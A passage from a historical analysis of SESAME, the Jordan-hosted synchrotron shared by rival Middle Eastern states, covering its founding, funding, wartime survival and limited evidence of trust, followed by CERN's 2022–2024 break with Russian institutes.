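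Relations in the region then worsened, and the committee withdrew to Turin. At a meeting there, Gustav-Adolf Voss, a former director of the German accelerator laboratory DESY, presented his and the American physicist Herman Winick's idea of moving BESSY I, a synchrotron light source in Berlin, to the Middle East. Rabinovici dates the proposal to 1996, but most other accounts give 1997. After reunification, Germany was replacing BESSY I with a more powerful source in the east of the city. *SESAME – a synchrotron light source in the Middle East* (Rungius, Flink and Riedel, 2022), an independent study based on interviews and the founders' own accounts, found earlier plans to send BESSY I to Poland or Romania.

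The German government agreed to give away the parts of BESSY I if somebody else paid to dismantle and ship them. In June 1999 UNESCO brought governments from the region together in Paris, and they set up an interim council under Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN. But the German research ministry thought the project too risky and wanted the machine dismantled by the end of the year. UNESCO's new director-general, Koïchiro Matsuura, saved the gift with $400,000 of Japanese government money that he was free to spend. Council members, Japanese scientists and others found another $200,000. Russian scientists took the machine apart and packed it with assembly instructions, and the boxes left for Jordan in June 2002.

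### Choosing Jordan

In the 1990s, before SESAME, JINR had given Cuba an accelerator, and UNESCO had asked Schopper to help turn it into a laboratory for Central America. Nobody would pay the roughly 600,000 dollars needed for a building, so the project failed and the accelerator went to waste. SESAME's interim council required the host country to provide the land, pay for the main building and admit scientists from anywhere in the world.

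Seven members proposed twelve sites between them. *Travels to the Far East* (Schopper and Gillies, 2024), part of a biography of Schopper, explains why most were dropped. Egypt would have taken too long to approve the plan, the Palestinian Authority could not afford the building, and Iran could not guarantee entry to all scientists. Israel offered no site because it expected the same problem. It favoured Jordan, provided Israeli scientists could cross the Allenby Bridge over the Jordan River. Rabinovici also asked for a Palestinian director, without success.

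At first Jordan's officials made no firm offer. Schopper then telephoned Isa Khubeis, who had been his student in Germany and was now vice-president of a Jordanian university. Khubeis invited him to dinner, where Prince Ghazi, a cousin of King Abdullah II, was also a guest. The prince made a call and arranged an appointment at the palace for the next morning. The king agreed to host the laboratory, and half an hour after the audience Schopper had a signed letter guaranteeing both conditions.

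Here a scientific friendship clearly helped produce a government decision. But the friends came from Germany and Jordan, which were not rivals, and the king risked little by accepting a laboratory that other countries wanted.

The interim council met at CERN on 10 and 11 April 2000 to choose SESAME's host country. Each member sent one person with authority to decide, and they voted in several rounds of secret ballots, so no government had to reject a neighbour's offer openly. Egypt and Iran withdrew before the last round. Jordan then beat Armenia, where a wealthy expatriate had offered to cover the costs.

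Five months later the second Palestinian uprising began, but the project outlasted the Oslo process that had made it possible. The interim council met in Cairo in March 2001, and the ten members present committed themselves to starting work in Jordan immediately, according to *SESAME goes to Jordan* (Journal of Synchrotron Radiation, 2001).

### How hostile states could share a council

States that do not recognise each other cannot easily sign a treaty together. Schopper followed the example of CERN's founders by working under UNESCO's auspices. Each government sent its acceptance of SESAME's statutes to UNESCO's director-general, so Iran could join the same organisation as Israel without signing an agreement with Israel. Irina Bokova, then head of UNESCO, and Chris Llewellyn Smith, then president of SESAME's council, later said in *How science is changing the map of the Middle East* that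 the project had a chance only with UNESCO's help. Both had an interest in praising the arrangement, but it is hard to see who else could have received acceptances from all these governments.

Schopper also based the statutes on CERN's convention. UNESCO's legal adviser sharply criticised his draft and held up the CERN convention as a better example, but quickly approved the draft after an awkward explanation. UNESCO's executive board gave its unanimous approval in May 2002 and called SESAME "a model that should be made known to other regions", as CERN Courier (2002) reported.

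King Abdullah and Matsuura attended the ground-breaking at Allan on 6 January 2003. By then enough governments had accepted the statutes for the permanent council to replace the interim one, although SESAME dates its formal existence from April 2004. Schopper and Gillies list the founding members as Bahrain, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey, with Cyprus and Iran joining soon afterwards. However, Physics Today's *Official SESAME* (2003) counts Iran among the founders.

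SESAME's *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications* contain several rules that matter for relations between rivals:

- Each member has one vote and so does UNESCO. Observers, which include the European Union and the United States, have none.
- The council decides on the budget, the programme, the director and new members by a two-thirds majority, so no single state has a veto.
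- The council can expel a member for failing to meet its obligations only if all the other members agree. One friendly government is enough to prevent it.
- Members could withdraw only after the end of 2011.
- SESAME may not do secret or military research and must eventually make its results available.

The choice of a light source also made it easier for governments to join SESAME. Rabinovici thought that such a machine, which serves fields from biology to archaeology, would attract enough users in a region with few specialists in any one of them. Rivals also need little cooperation to use it. A research team applies with its own project, comes for a few days and takes its data home, so Iranians can use the machine without having Israeli co-authors. SESAME's scientists therefore have fewer occasions to rely on each other than those at CERN, where physicists from many countries build and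 run a detector together.

The council elected presidents from outside the region, so no government had to accept a rival's citizen in the chair. Schopper served until 2008, Llewellyn Smith until 2017, and then Rolf Heuer took over. All three had been directors-general of CERN. People from the region held other senior posts. Khaled Toukan of Jordan became director, Egyptians ran the administration, and in 2011 a Palestinian, Salman Salman, chaired the finance committee. Jordan had diplomatic relations with the other founding members and could admit all their delegates. Travel restrictions prevented most of the others from hosting council meetings.

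### Paying for the machine

The statutes required members to pay annual contributions, but left SESAME to seek much of the money for equipment from sponsors. This was a reasonable plan when the founders meant to rebuild BESSY I with slightly more energy. Critics objected that such a machine would be useful only for training. By 2004 the council had decided to build a new, much more powerful storage ring, the main ring in which electrons circulate, and to use parts of BESSY I only to supply it with electrons.

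Schopper had asked the European Union for 10 million euros in July 2001. The European Commission arranged an outside evaluation and sent him a list of questions. He answered them in August 2003, and the Commission then refused. Its officials would deal only with the Jordanian government. They sent documents to Jordan's embassy in Brussels, which had them translated into Arabic for Amman, where someone translated them back into English for Schopper. He recognised none of the names on the list of participants for a meeting in March 2004, although he knew almost everyone who attended. The Commission now considered the project good, but offered only 1.2 million euros through a programme for Jordan. When the building opened in November 2008, SESAME still had no money for the ring.

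As the staff became discouraged, Rabinovici asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million. Its officials visited the site and agreed, on condition that other members also contributed. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey pledged $5 million each. Supporters had hoped that Egypt would join them, but its government was in turmoil after the 2011 revolution. Israel's condition protected it from paying for a ring that nobody else would help to finish. The agreement therefore shows that the four governments wanted the machine, but it provides little evidence of whether they trusted each other.

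Scientific American's *Particles for Peace* reported that SESAME still needed about 15 million dollars and was asking the United States and the European Union for it. The European Commission had difficulty paying SESAME directly, and Heuer, who was then running CERN, helped find a way round this. In May 2013 the Commission and CERN announced that CERN would receive 5 million euros to work with SESAME's staff on designing and buying the ring's magnets. Italy gave another million euros in 2014 for the cavities that accelerate the electrons. According to Lausi and colleagues, the members' pledges had encouraged both grants.

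In December 2013 the roof of the SESAME building collapsed under snow. The contractor paid two-thirds of the cost of a new one and Jordan paid the rest. Jordan had also paid for deeper foundations earlier, when the ground proved unsuitable. While the building had no roof, the staff covered the equipment with plastic sheets and got the booster, the ring that feeds the main one, to its full energy. Electrons first circled the main ring in January 2017.

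Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid what they had pledged. Iran had still not done so in 2025, and it had stopped paying its annual contributions after 2011 because international sanctions blocked the transfers. Rungius and her co-authors write that Iran was willing to pay. Rabinovici, more guardedly, says that it "claims" to recognise its commitment. While the transfers were blocked, the other members could not find out whether Iran would otherwise have paid.

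The rules for arrears allowed for such a case. A member that owes more than a year's contribution loses its vote, and one that pays nothing for four years in a row loses its membership, but the council can make an exception when the reason is beyond the member's control. The council was patient even with Bahrain, whose arrears nobody has attributed to sanctions. Bahrain had paid nothing since 2005, but the council asked it to return and did not end its membership until April 2017. Rungius and colleagues point out that expelling a debtor would also remove a possible source of income.

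Other members also fell behind. In 2018 the annual share was $913,000 each for Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey, about $520,000 each for Cyprus, Egypt and Jordan, and about $50,000 for Palestine. Only Cyprus, Israel, Jordan and Turkey generally paid in full. Their shares came to about $2.9 million of the $5.3 million due, roughly what SESAME spent on running costs that year. Poverty explains part of the shortfall, since most members have very small science budgets, but Rungius and colleagues think some governments also lacked interest.

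### The killings, the flotilla and the name of Palestine

In January 2010 a bomb on a motorcycle killed the Iranian physicist Masoud Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. *Despite conflicts, Mideast research center to launch in fall* (Laub, 2017), an interview with Toukan, reports that Alimohammadi had attended a SESAME council meeting in Jordan several days before his death. That November a bomb killed a second physicist, Majid Shahriari. *Israel, the Palestinian Authority, and the values of science* (Physics Today, 2011) quotes a report in Nature that both men had belonged to SESAME's Iranian delegation. Neither Laub nor Physics Today offers evidence that their work for SESAME was the motive.

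The council met again six months after the first killing, its usual interval. Iran made the larger concession by continuing to share a council with a state it accused of murdering its delegate. Its government has not explained why it stayed. It may have wanted to keep access to foreign training and equipment while sanctions were cutting off other routes. Iran hoped to build its own synchrotron, and an Iranian physicist, Javad Rahighi, chaired SESAME's training committee for a time. Leaving would also have pleased Israel, and staying did not oblige Iran to recognise it.

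The second crisis came in May 2010, when Israeli commandos boarded a ship that was trying to break the blockade of Gaza and killed nine Turkish activists. Toukan remembered "a very tense moment" in the council but mentioned no concession by either government. Turkey and Israel both stayed, and less than two years later each pledged its $5 million, although the quarrel over the raid was still unresolved. The council had no power over the blockade, so neither delegation had to settle the matter there. Rabinovici says most meetings were free of politics. He adds that members removed some political disputes from the agenda, while others left "a bitter taste".

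The quarrel over what to call the Palestinians was harder to avoid because it concerned SESAME's own documents. Schopper had already dealt with it once, while preparing the statutes. He sat in an office in Amman with Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, on one telephone and a ministry in Jerusalem on another, until both sides accepted a reference to the Palestinian Authority on behalf of the PLO. The annex to the statutes lists "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority".

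After the United Nations General Assembly raised the Palestinians' status in 2012, they asked SESAME to list them as the "State of Palestine". Toukan said that Israel threatened to leave; Israel's science ministry would not comment on closed meetings. The Arab members persuaded the Palestinians to drop the demand for the time being so that the project could survive. Later, when Heuer was president, the council quietly adopted the name "Palestine". This gave the Palestinians much of what they had wanted, and Israel did not leave over it.

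The dispute over the name is the best evidence that the members valued the laboratory, because Arab governments pressed the Palestinians in order to keep Israel in it. They had practical reasons, since Israel was one of the few members that paid reliably, and some people Rungius and her colleagues met believed that the European Union would not have supported SESAME without Israel. The Palestinians could wait without giving up their objection, as they could raise the name again at any later meeting.

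SESAME also suffered when the same conflict affected UNESCO, which had given the project legal cover. The United States, UNESCO's largest contributor, stopped paying after UNESCO recognised Palestine. Schopper asked UNESCO for help with SESAME in this period and got none.

### Members and European sponsors

Physics Today's *Middle East synchrotron light source is set to start up* (2016) put the cost of construction so far at 80 million dollars. Most of this came from the region, with the members providing 49 million, or about 61%. The European Union had provided 11 million and Italy 2.9 million. Jordan had also given the land and the building. Half a year later, Laub put the cost of the first phase at about 100 million dollars.

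The members deserve a smaller share of the credit if one counts knowledge as well as money. Hardly anyone in the region had built an accelerator. European laboratories supplied experienced engineers, trained SESAME's staff and donated much of the equipment for the first beamlines, the stations where users do their experiments. Rungius and her co-authors conclude that the worldwide community of synchrotron builders produced SESAME, and they found little cooperation between the members. They write that the European Union and the laboratories did far more than individual European governments, most of which were not very active.

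The order of events suggests that the members deserve credit for getting the ring funded. European officials studied the project for more than ten years and put money into the ring only after four members had pledged their own. But only three of the four paid. These were Israel, Jordan and Turkey, which all had diplomatic relations with one another. Iran and Israel, the pair that made SESAME famous, never funded the ring together, because Iran did not pay its pledge.

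Politics also made the laboratory slower to build. Rungius and colleagues heard that Jordan's royal family and other donors in the region could have given more, but that SESAME had to avoid looking like one country's project. Taiwan and South Korea, which also had to learn the technology from foreigners, were each ready to spend about 100 million dollars on a machine of their own. Saudi Arabia stayed out and the American government showed little interest, which the Swiss newspaper Le Temps attributed to Iran's membership. Rabinovici estimates that SESAME took about 25 years to set up, while CERN took less than ten.

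European help caused some resentment too. The researchers met scientists from the region who thought Germany had got rid of an obsolete machine, or who suspected a political agenda behind the talk of peace. The researchers held only five long interviews and some shorter conversations at a users' meeting, so they could not say how common these views were.

King Abdullah opened SESAME on 16 May 2017. Rabinovici was amazed that the members' delegates stayed in the room and listened to each other's speeches, because they commonly walk out at other international organisations. The laboratory still lacked a dormitory, offices and a cafeteria. SESAME's appeals for money had stressed the importance of the cafeteria at CERN, where Soviet, American and European scientists could meet during the Cold War, but SESAME's own cafeteria did not open until 2019.

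## SESAME in use and in wartime, 2017–2026

### A small laboratory with growing demand

SESAME's first call for proposals drew 55, of which 19 won beam time. By 2025 it had received 1,038 proposals from 45 countries, with about 150 in each recent six-month round, according to Lausi and colleagues. Its experiments had led to 133 publications by March 2025. Five beamlines were in operation, and the building had room for more than 20. A Turkish consortium was paying for the sixth, the first that a member has built, and part of its time will be reserved for Turkish users.

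Much of the research has practical uses in the region. One team identified the main iron mineral in polluted soil beside a Jordanian steel factory, a finding that should help with the clean-up. Other teams study catalysts that could replace platinum in fuel cells. A trial on the tomography beamline showed that researchers will be able to read papyri too fragile to unroll.

Electricity used to take up 30–40% of SESAME's annual budget, and its cost forced the machine to stop for weeks in 2018. Since February 2019, a solar plant built with European Union money has met all the laboratory's electricity needs.

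Khaled Toukan, SESAME's director, sorted the first 729 proposals by country in his talk *Herwig Schopper* (2024). The last round he included closed on 30 September 2023, a week before Hamas attacked Israel, so his figures cover only proposals submitted before the wars.

| Country | Proposals | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 156 | 21% |
| Turkey | 120 | 16% |
| Jordan | 92 | 13% |
| Iran | 90 | 12% |
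| Pakistan | 74 | 10% |
| Cyprus | 30 | 4% |
| Palestine | 23 | 3% |
| Israel | 19 | 3% |
| Non-members | 125 | 17% |

Israel is one of the few members that generally pay in full, yet its scientists submitted the fewest proposals. They have direct access to better synchrotrons in Grenoble and Trieste, as Rungius and colleagues point out. Iran has paid no annual contribution since 2011, but Iranians submitted nearly five times as many proposals as Israelis. At least one Iranian proposal succeeded, since DESY (2019) lists an Iranian project among the nine that won time on the infrared beamline in an early round. Israeli money has therefore helped run a machine that Iranians use. The paying members are making a real concession, but it costs them little because the ring needs about the same power and staff whoever uses it.

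### Separate teams at one machine

Giorgio Paolucci, then the scientific director, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2018 that SESAME's philosophy was for experts from different countries to "work together, experiment together, and publish research together". Toukan's figures cannot show how often experts from different countries collaborate. His country totals add up to exactly 729, so he must have counted each proposal under one country, presumably that of the lead applicant. A joint project by an Egyptian and an Israeli would be listed under only one of their countries.

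Israelis led at most 19 proposals, so fewer than 3 in 100 proposals can have had an Israeli leading and a partner from a hostile state. Israelis may also have joined projects that other people led.

The joint projects that SESAME publicises mostly link countries on good terms. *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026), a collection of the laboratory's news, describes a study of ancient glass by users from Italy, Jordan, Palestine, Switzerland and Turkey. Another team came from China, Germany, Norway and Pakistan. Two Iraqi institutes took part in a fossil project of the Natural History Museum in London. None of these projects brought together Israelis and Palestinians, or Israelis and Iranians. SESAME would have good reason to publicise such a project, though the researchers might have good reason to ask it not to.

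Journalists have sometimes relied on hope where evidence is missing. Harvard Magazine's *A Ray of Light amid Middle East Devastation*, published during the war in Gaza, says that Israelis and Palestinians at SESAME "together examine clues to the fundamental nature of the universe". The article names no such project, and SESAME's users study materials, cells and artefacts rather than fundamental physics. Lisa Randall, the physicist interviewed in the article, said only that she wanted to bring together people who could develop some trust.

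Most users therefore seem to come in separate national teams. Contact between nationalities is more likely among the staff and at the training courses and annual users' meetings, which had brought together hundreds of mostly young scientists by 2019. Rungius and colleagues counted about 66 employees, from Jordan, the wider region and beyond, and thought that science diplomacy, in the sense of bonds between people, happened in the staff's daily work.

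SESAME could easily find out how many projects are joint. Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025) told Turkish scientists that users would soon have to file a short report on every session of beam time. Adding a question about the countries of everyone who took part would give the laboratory its first good evidence on whether it is meeting its political aim.

### What stands in the way of Palestinians

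Palestinians submitted slightly more proposals than Israelis, from a population roughly half the size, so they do not lack interest, but their journey is harder. A physicist from Ramallah normally reaches Jordan by the Allenby Bridge, where Israel controls the western side. Jordan has promised to admit all scientists, but that does not oblige Israel to let Palestinians out.

Travel funding has also been unequal. The European Union's CALIPSOplus programme paid for research trips to SESAME by scientists from Israel, Turkey and Cyprus, along with other European users. It did not cover Palestinians, Jordanians, Egyptians, Iranians or Pakistanis, who had to fund their trips some other way.

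Inexperience is another difficulty. Arab researchers told Rungius and her co-authors that European synchrotrons seldom accept their proposals, and people who have never used a synchrotron are likely to write weaker proposals. In the early round that DESY lists, reviewers rejected the only Palestinian proposal for the infrared beamline. They also rejected all four from Pakistan, so the decision is not evidence of bias against Palestinians.

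### What scientists said about peace in 2018

The study by Rungius, Flink and Riedel is the most careful independent look at how people at SESAME regard its political mission. The researchers conducted five interviews with people chosen to represent the council and its supporters, the laboratory's managers, its outside advisers and its users. In December 2018 they attended the users' meeting in Amman and talked to delegates around a council meeting in Paris, whose sessions were closed to them. They promised anonymity and could not release the transcripts, so other scholars cannot check their interpretation. Because the machine had been open to users for only five months, their material is better evidence of what people expected from SESAME than of what it did to them, and the researchers said they could not assess its effect on peace.

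They found that the story of science for peace was received differently inside and outside the region. Abroad, the comparison with CERN made the project's purpose immediately clear to donors and journalists and gave it credibility. Within the region, the comparison caused suspicion, and some Arab researchers saw another purpose for SESAME, which was to make up for their exclusion from Western laboratories.

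One scientist accepted that any Israeli who came to SESAME "has the right to work", but said he would never collaborate with one while Palestinian refugees could not go home. He said a group had walked out of a recent users' meeting when an Israeli began to speak. This is tolerance without trust, because he was willing to share a machine with Israelis and read their published results, but not to depend on them for anything. He claimed that everyone in the region would do the same, but other interviews contradict this. A scientist who worked at SESAME called it an "oasis of peace".

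These two people disagreed about Israelis but agreed that research had to come first. The paper gives the same advice, arguing that SESAME will do most for diplomacy if it does not try to be a diplomatic project above all else, because it can bring people together only if it is worth visiting. It warns that too explicit a peace mission might tempt people to stage political conflicts there, though it calls this unlikely.

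The advice makes sense for a laboratory that some of its users distrust, but it has two drawbacks. The peace story may have helped to raise money, though the authors admitted they did not know how much. Good science also does not by itself bring users from different countries together. If reviewers give beam time to the best proposals, and these come from separate national teams, SESAME could become an excellent laboratory whose users hardly meet.

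### Nine scientists who would not speak

For its December 2024 issue, the Swiss research magazine Horizons asked nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt for their views, but none would share them publicly. Some felt uncomfortable talking about peace "when bombs are falling". Others were resigned, and said that politicians in the region did whatever they liked and did not listen to scientists.

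Because they stayed silent, the public testimony comes from people who can speak at little risk. Their silence does not prove that they distrusted Israelis, since a Palestinian might value the laboratory and still fear what neighbours or an employer would say about an interview on peace with Israel.

Two scientists did give interviews. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, had been to SESAME three times. He enjoyed working with the Egyptian scientist who runs one of the beamlines, and had shared a guest house with a researcher from Iran. He called SESAME a great story of regional cooperation but "just a drop in the ocean" as peacebuilding. He said it needed more beamlines and staff to create demand and encourage collaboration between countries. Visitors who stay on site get to know one another, but most of the staff live in Amman and take the bus home at four in the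 afternoon.

Gorfman's experience is good evidence that an Israeli can be at ease with Iranians at SESAME, but it does little to show that SESAME put him at ease, because he had already been working with Iranians for years in other research groups. He also met people from all over the world at the synchrotrons in France, Germany and Italy. He said his colleagues' nationality played no role for him.

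Serdar Altın, a physicist at Inonu University in Turkey, visited SESAME twice in 2023 and once in 2024. He valued it because beam time was easier to get there than at SOLEIL, the French synchrotron. He also had a project with researchers from Pakistan, which he found more equal than working with Europeans or Americans because he sometimes did more of the teaching. In his view, lack of money hurt science in the region more than political tension did. The fall of the Turkish lira had made travel very expensive. Turkey has diplomatic relations with most of SESAME's members, though not with Cyprus, so his experience is weak evidence about the most hostile pairs.

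### From the war in Gaza to the war of June 2025

Gorfman cancelled his fourth visit, which had been planned for 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas's attack. More than a year later, he doubted that he could persuade his students to go and said he would hesitate himself, though he meant to return when things improved.

The laboratory kept operating without him. Its tomography beamline received its first users on 11 February 2024, while Israel was fighting in Gaza. The number of proposals grew by 309 between the round that closed in September 2023 and the count Lausi and colleagues published in 2025. The increase shows steady demand overall, but the total could rise even if Israelis and Palestinians stopped applying.

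The council also kept meeting at its usual rate of twice a year, holding its 42nd meeting in Barcelona in July 2023 and its 48th in May 2026.

In May 2025 a committee working towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons met in Amman. The programme included a technical visit to SESAME, according to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. A month later Israel and Iran were at war. An Iranian missile hit laboratories in Israel, and Jacob Hanna, a stem cell biologist, said the ceiling of his laboratory had collapsed. His students saved hundreds of frozen cell lines by moving them to reserve tanks in the basement, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Scientists Scramble to Save Work After Iranian Missile Hits Labs*.

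SESAME's membership survived that war, but Lausi and colleagues noted in 2025, without giving a reason, that Pakistan was inclined to leave.

### The 2026 war and the meeting in Grenoble

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In April *Physics World* reported on an open letter from scientists about attacks on Iranian research institutions, many of which Iranians had built up over decades under sanctions. Iranian universities closed or moved their courses online, but a nationwide blackout almost entirely cut off the internet for 88 days, until late May, according to Security on Screen's *Global Situational Awareness*.

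The blackout probably cut Iranians off from SESAME as well. According to *SESAME call for proposals* (2025), scientists can apply for beamtime only through an online portal. The round for April to September 2026 had closed the previous November, so some Iranians may have won time they could not use. If the following round kept to the same timetable, its deadline fell in mid-May, when few people in Iran could get online.

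In April the three governments agreed on a two-week ceasefire, which Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks 'normalised'* (2026) described as a relief to universities across the region. The SESAME council met on 19 and 20 May at the European synchrotron in Grenoble and did ordinary business. During the meeting Elettra Sincrotrone Trieste, the Italian synchrotron laboratory, signed an agreement to hand over a magnetic device it no longer needed after an upgrade.

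Public accounts do not establish whether both Israeli and Iranian delegates attended the Grenoble meeting. ESRF, the host, listed all eight member states and described the delegates' tour of its beamlines, but did not say which countries sent delegates. Iran could have sent a diplomat already in Europe even if travel from Tehran was difficult. Until an attendance list or a participant's account appears, the meeting is evidence that the council functioned in wartime, but not that Israelis and Iranians sat down together.

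In June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a framework agreement to end the war, as Al-Monitor's *US, Israel nukes brought no advantage in Mideast war talks* (2026) reported. It did not hold, and in July the fighting reached Jordan:

- On 17 July an Iranian missile attack on a base in Jordan killed two American service members, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.
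- On 22 July Jordanian state media reported the interception of six Iranian missiles, and the European Union's aviation safety agency asked airlines to stay out of Jordanian airspace. L'Orient Today's *EU aviation agency adds Jordan to no-fly warning list as fighting continues* (2026) carried both reports.
- On 3 and 4 September Iran launched drones and missiles at American bases in Jordan, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, as ISW's *Iran Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) recorded.
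- Early that month Jordan also said it had intercepted 10 of 13 ballistic missiles in a single exchange, according to the London-based broadcaster Iran International.

Iran, a SESAME member, was firing missiles at American forces in Jordan, which hosts the laboratory and admits Iranian scientists to it.

SESAME had scheduled beam time for these months, but that does not prove that the machine ran or that anyone came. SESAME was still working with Jordanian institutions in early August, when the news site Khaberni reported that a delegation from the University of Petra had discussed joint projects using its equipment. Jordanians can drive to Allan, but Egyptians, Turks and Pakistanis usually have to fly, so the airspace warning probably kept many of them away.

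SESAME gained new support during the fighting. Germany had announced in November 2025 that it would seek closer ties. In Cogeril's *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME*, Rolf Heuer, the council's president, welcomed this as recognition of many years of regional cooperation. Germany signed the agreement in Berlin on 11 September 2026, a week after the missile attacks at the start of that month. Khaberni quoted Toukan as calling it a resounding endorsement of science diplomacy as a tool for global stability. Iraq's membership would have been more telling, because Iraq belongs to the region and its scientists need the machine. The council unanimously approved Iraq's request for associate membership in July 2023, but Germany became the first associate member, so Iraq had not completed the process three years later.

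### Why survival is weak evidence of trust

ESRF still listed all eight SESAME members in May 2026, including Pakistan. This is impressive for an organisation whose members had been bombing each other, but they have to do little to remain members. Iran has kept its seat for 15 years without paying, and neither Iran nor Israel has to rely on the other for anything important. The rules and outside help that protect SESAME from its members' quarrels also leave those members few chances to show that they trust each other.

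The evidence on trust among scientists is mixed and comes mostly from individual accounts. Gorfman was at ease with an Iranian housemate, but there was also a walk-out in Amman, and nobody knows which is more typical. The mixed teams on the staff may have built more lasting trust, since they have worked together for years, but most of their published testimony comes from people whose job includes promoting the laboratory.

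Institutional trust has grown mainly between SESAME and the European laboratories that helped to build it. In 2018 SESAME became the first associate of their league of light sources. It has had to earn the confidence of universities in its own region by running reliably, but in 2018 it delivered only 15 weeks of beam and could not keep all its appointments. One scientist told Rungius and colleagues that the repeated delays had damaged trust in collaborating with SESAME. The growth in proposals suggests that trust has since recovered, but none of these examples shows trust between Israeli and Iranian institutions.

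There are only hints about SESAME's effect on the wider societies, and they are discouraging. None of the nine scientists whom Horizons approached praised it under their own name, which suggests that publicity about SESAME may not have made cooperation with Israelis respectable in Egypt, Iran or Palestine. However, the magazine asked during a war, and the answers might have been different in the summer of 2023.

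The evidence suggests that SESAME has had no noticeable effect on relations between governments. In 2018 Paolucci told The Jordan Times that, to his knowledge, SESAME was the only organisation in the world with Iran and Israel at the same table. That was an overstatement, since both belong to the United Nations, but few other bodies are so small that the two delegations can hardly avoid each other. Seven years later the two states were at war. A laboratory with a budget of a few million dollars could not fairly be expected to prevent that, so a fairer test is whether officials used its meetings to pass messages or calm a crisis, as some SESAME supporters believe scientists did in CERN's cafeteria during the Cold War. ESRF's account of the Grenoble meeting mentions only training, equipment and beamlines.

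## CERN's break with Russia and its exception for Dubna

CERN's exchanges with Moscow continued through the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the boycott over Yuri Orlov and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. But Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and by December 2024 CERN had ended its cooperation with every institute in Russia except JINR at Dubna.

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and had no vote in the Council. Its institutes worked at the laboratory under a five-year International Cooperation Agreement, last signed in 2019. According to *Window to the West* (2024), an article on the Russian-language science news site T-invariant, Russia applied for associate membership in 2012 and withdrew the application in March 2018. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016.

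### The decisions in order

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and decided that CERN would start no new collaborations with Russia or its institutions. The member states had not yet decided to end all collaboration, although Euronews (2022) reported that they had.

In the preamble to its resolution, CERN (2022) noted that all 23 member states had just voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution deploring the invasion. The General Assembly condemned Russia but imposed no sanctions, so accounts of CERN enforcing United Nations sanctions are mistaken. The Council promised that CERN would comply with all "applicable" sanctions, which in practice came from the European Union and national governments. It also acknowledged the many Russian scientists who rejected the invasion, and said CERN had "trustfully cooperated" with many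 of them.

On 25 March the Council condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. CERN's managers had already stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. The Council approved, and took three further steps:

- It withdrew CERN's scientists from the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions, and excluded those institutions' scientists from CERN's committees.
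- It suspended or cancelled all joint events.
- It stopped granting contracts of association, which give visiting researchers their status at CERN, to anyone new from a Russian or Belarusian institution.

The same day, CERN took similar measures against JINR. It suspended JINR's observer status, stopped using its own observer rights at Dubna and ruled out new collaborations with JINR.

On 16 June 2022 the Council said in *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when it expired, but would keep watching events in Ukraine. In a separate resolution on JINR, whose agreement ran until January 2025, it promised only a review. Both agreements renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave six months' notice.

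The Council made the final decision on 15 December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024. *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024) quotes the resolution, which also ended the separate agreements under which Russian institutes took part in individual experiments. Russian scientists could stay if they worked for an institute outside Russia.

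CERN therefore let the agreement with Russia run its full five-year term, although it had suspended much of the cooperation it covered. Either side could leave the agreement when the term ended, and CERN chose to do so.

### How many scientists lost access

Reported numbers of scientists affected by the break range from fewer than 350 to roughly 1,200 because they count different people at different times. In March 2022 The Independent reported that nearly 7% of CERN's approximately 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions, which would be roughly 1,200 people. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) gives a pre-war figure of about 1,000. Several hundred of them belonged to JINR, so they kept their access.

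CERN's later figures exclude JINR. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) quoted CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, as saying in September 2024 that fewer than 500 scientists would have to stop working with CERN. According to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024), fewer than 350 remained the day before the agreement ended, and most of them did not live in Geneva. The number had fallen partly because Russian institutes could not send anyone new after March 2022 and partly because people were finding other employers. About 90 moved to institutes in Europe or the United States and could continue at CERN. Around 15 scientists at Belarusian institutes had already lost access in June.

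Colleagues spent more than two years helping Russians find these jobs. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified a few dozen scientists who could not or did not want to return to Russia, some because they had signed statements against the government. CERN also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator and experiments. The rehirings show that colleagues could remain loyal to each other after their institutions broke off relations, though CERN was also meeting its own needs.

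The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Scientists who returned to Russian institutes would be listed as authors on new publications for a year, as is usual for anyone who leaves an experiment.

### What it cost, and whose names went on the papers

Russian institutes had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5% of the running costs of the LHC's experiments. They had also promised equipment for upgrading the accelerator and its detectors. Mnich valued this equipment at 50 million francs, spread over several years, and Marsollier at 40 million. Even the higher figure is about 4% of CERN's budget for one year. CERN and other partners took over the costs, and Marsollier expected no delay to the upgrade.

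Expertise was harder to replace. Scientists from Russian institutes had helped to design, build and run ATLAS, one of the LHC's four main experiments, and they had to teach their tasks to others. Mnich thought that most of this transfer had succeeded, but that there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". Some Russian institutes helped with the transfer. The Institute of Nuclear Physics of the Russian Academy's Siberian branch said in 2024 that it was handing its work over to colleagues from CERN's member states. The institute kept its commitments to a partner that was about to exclude it, which is better evidence of its reliability than its cooperation in easier years.

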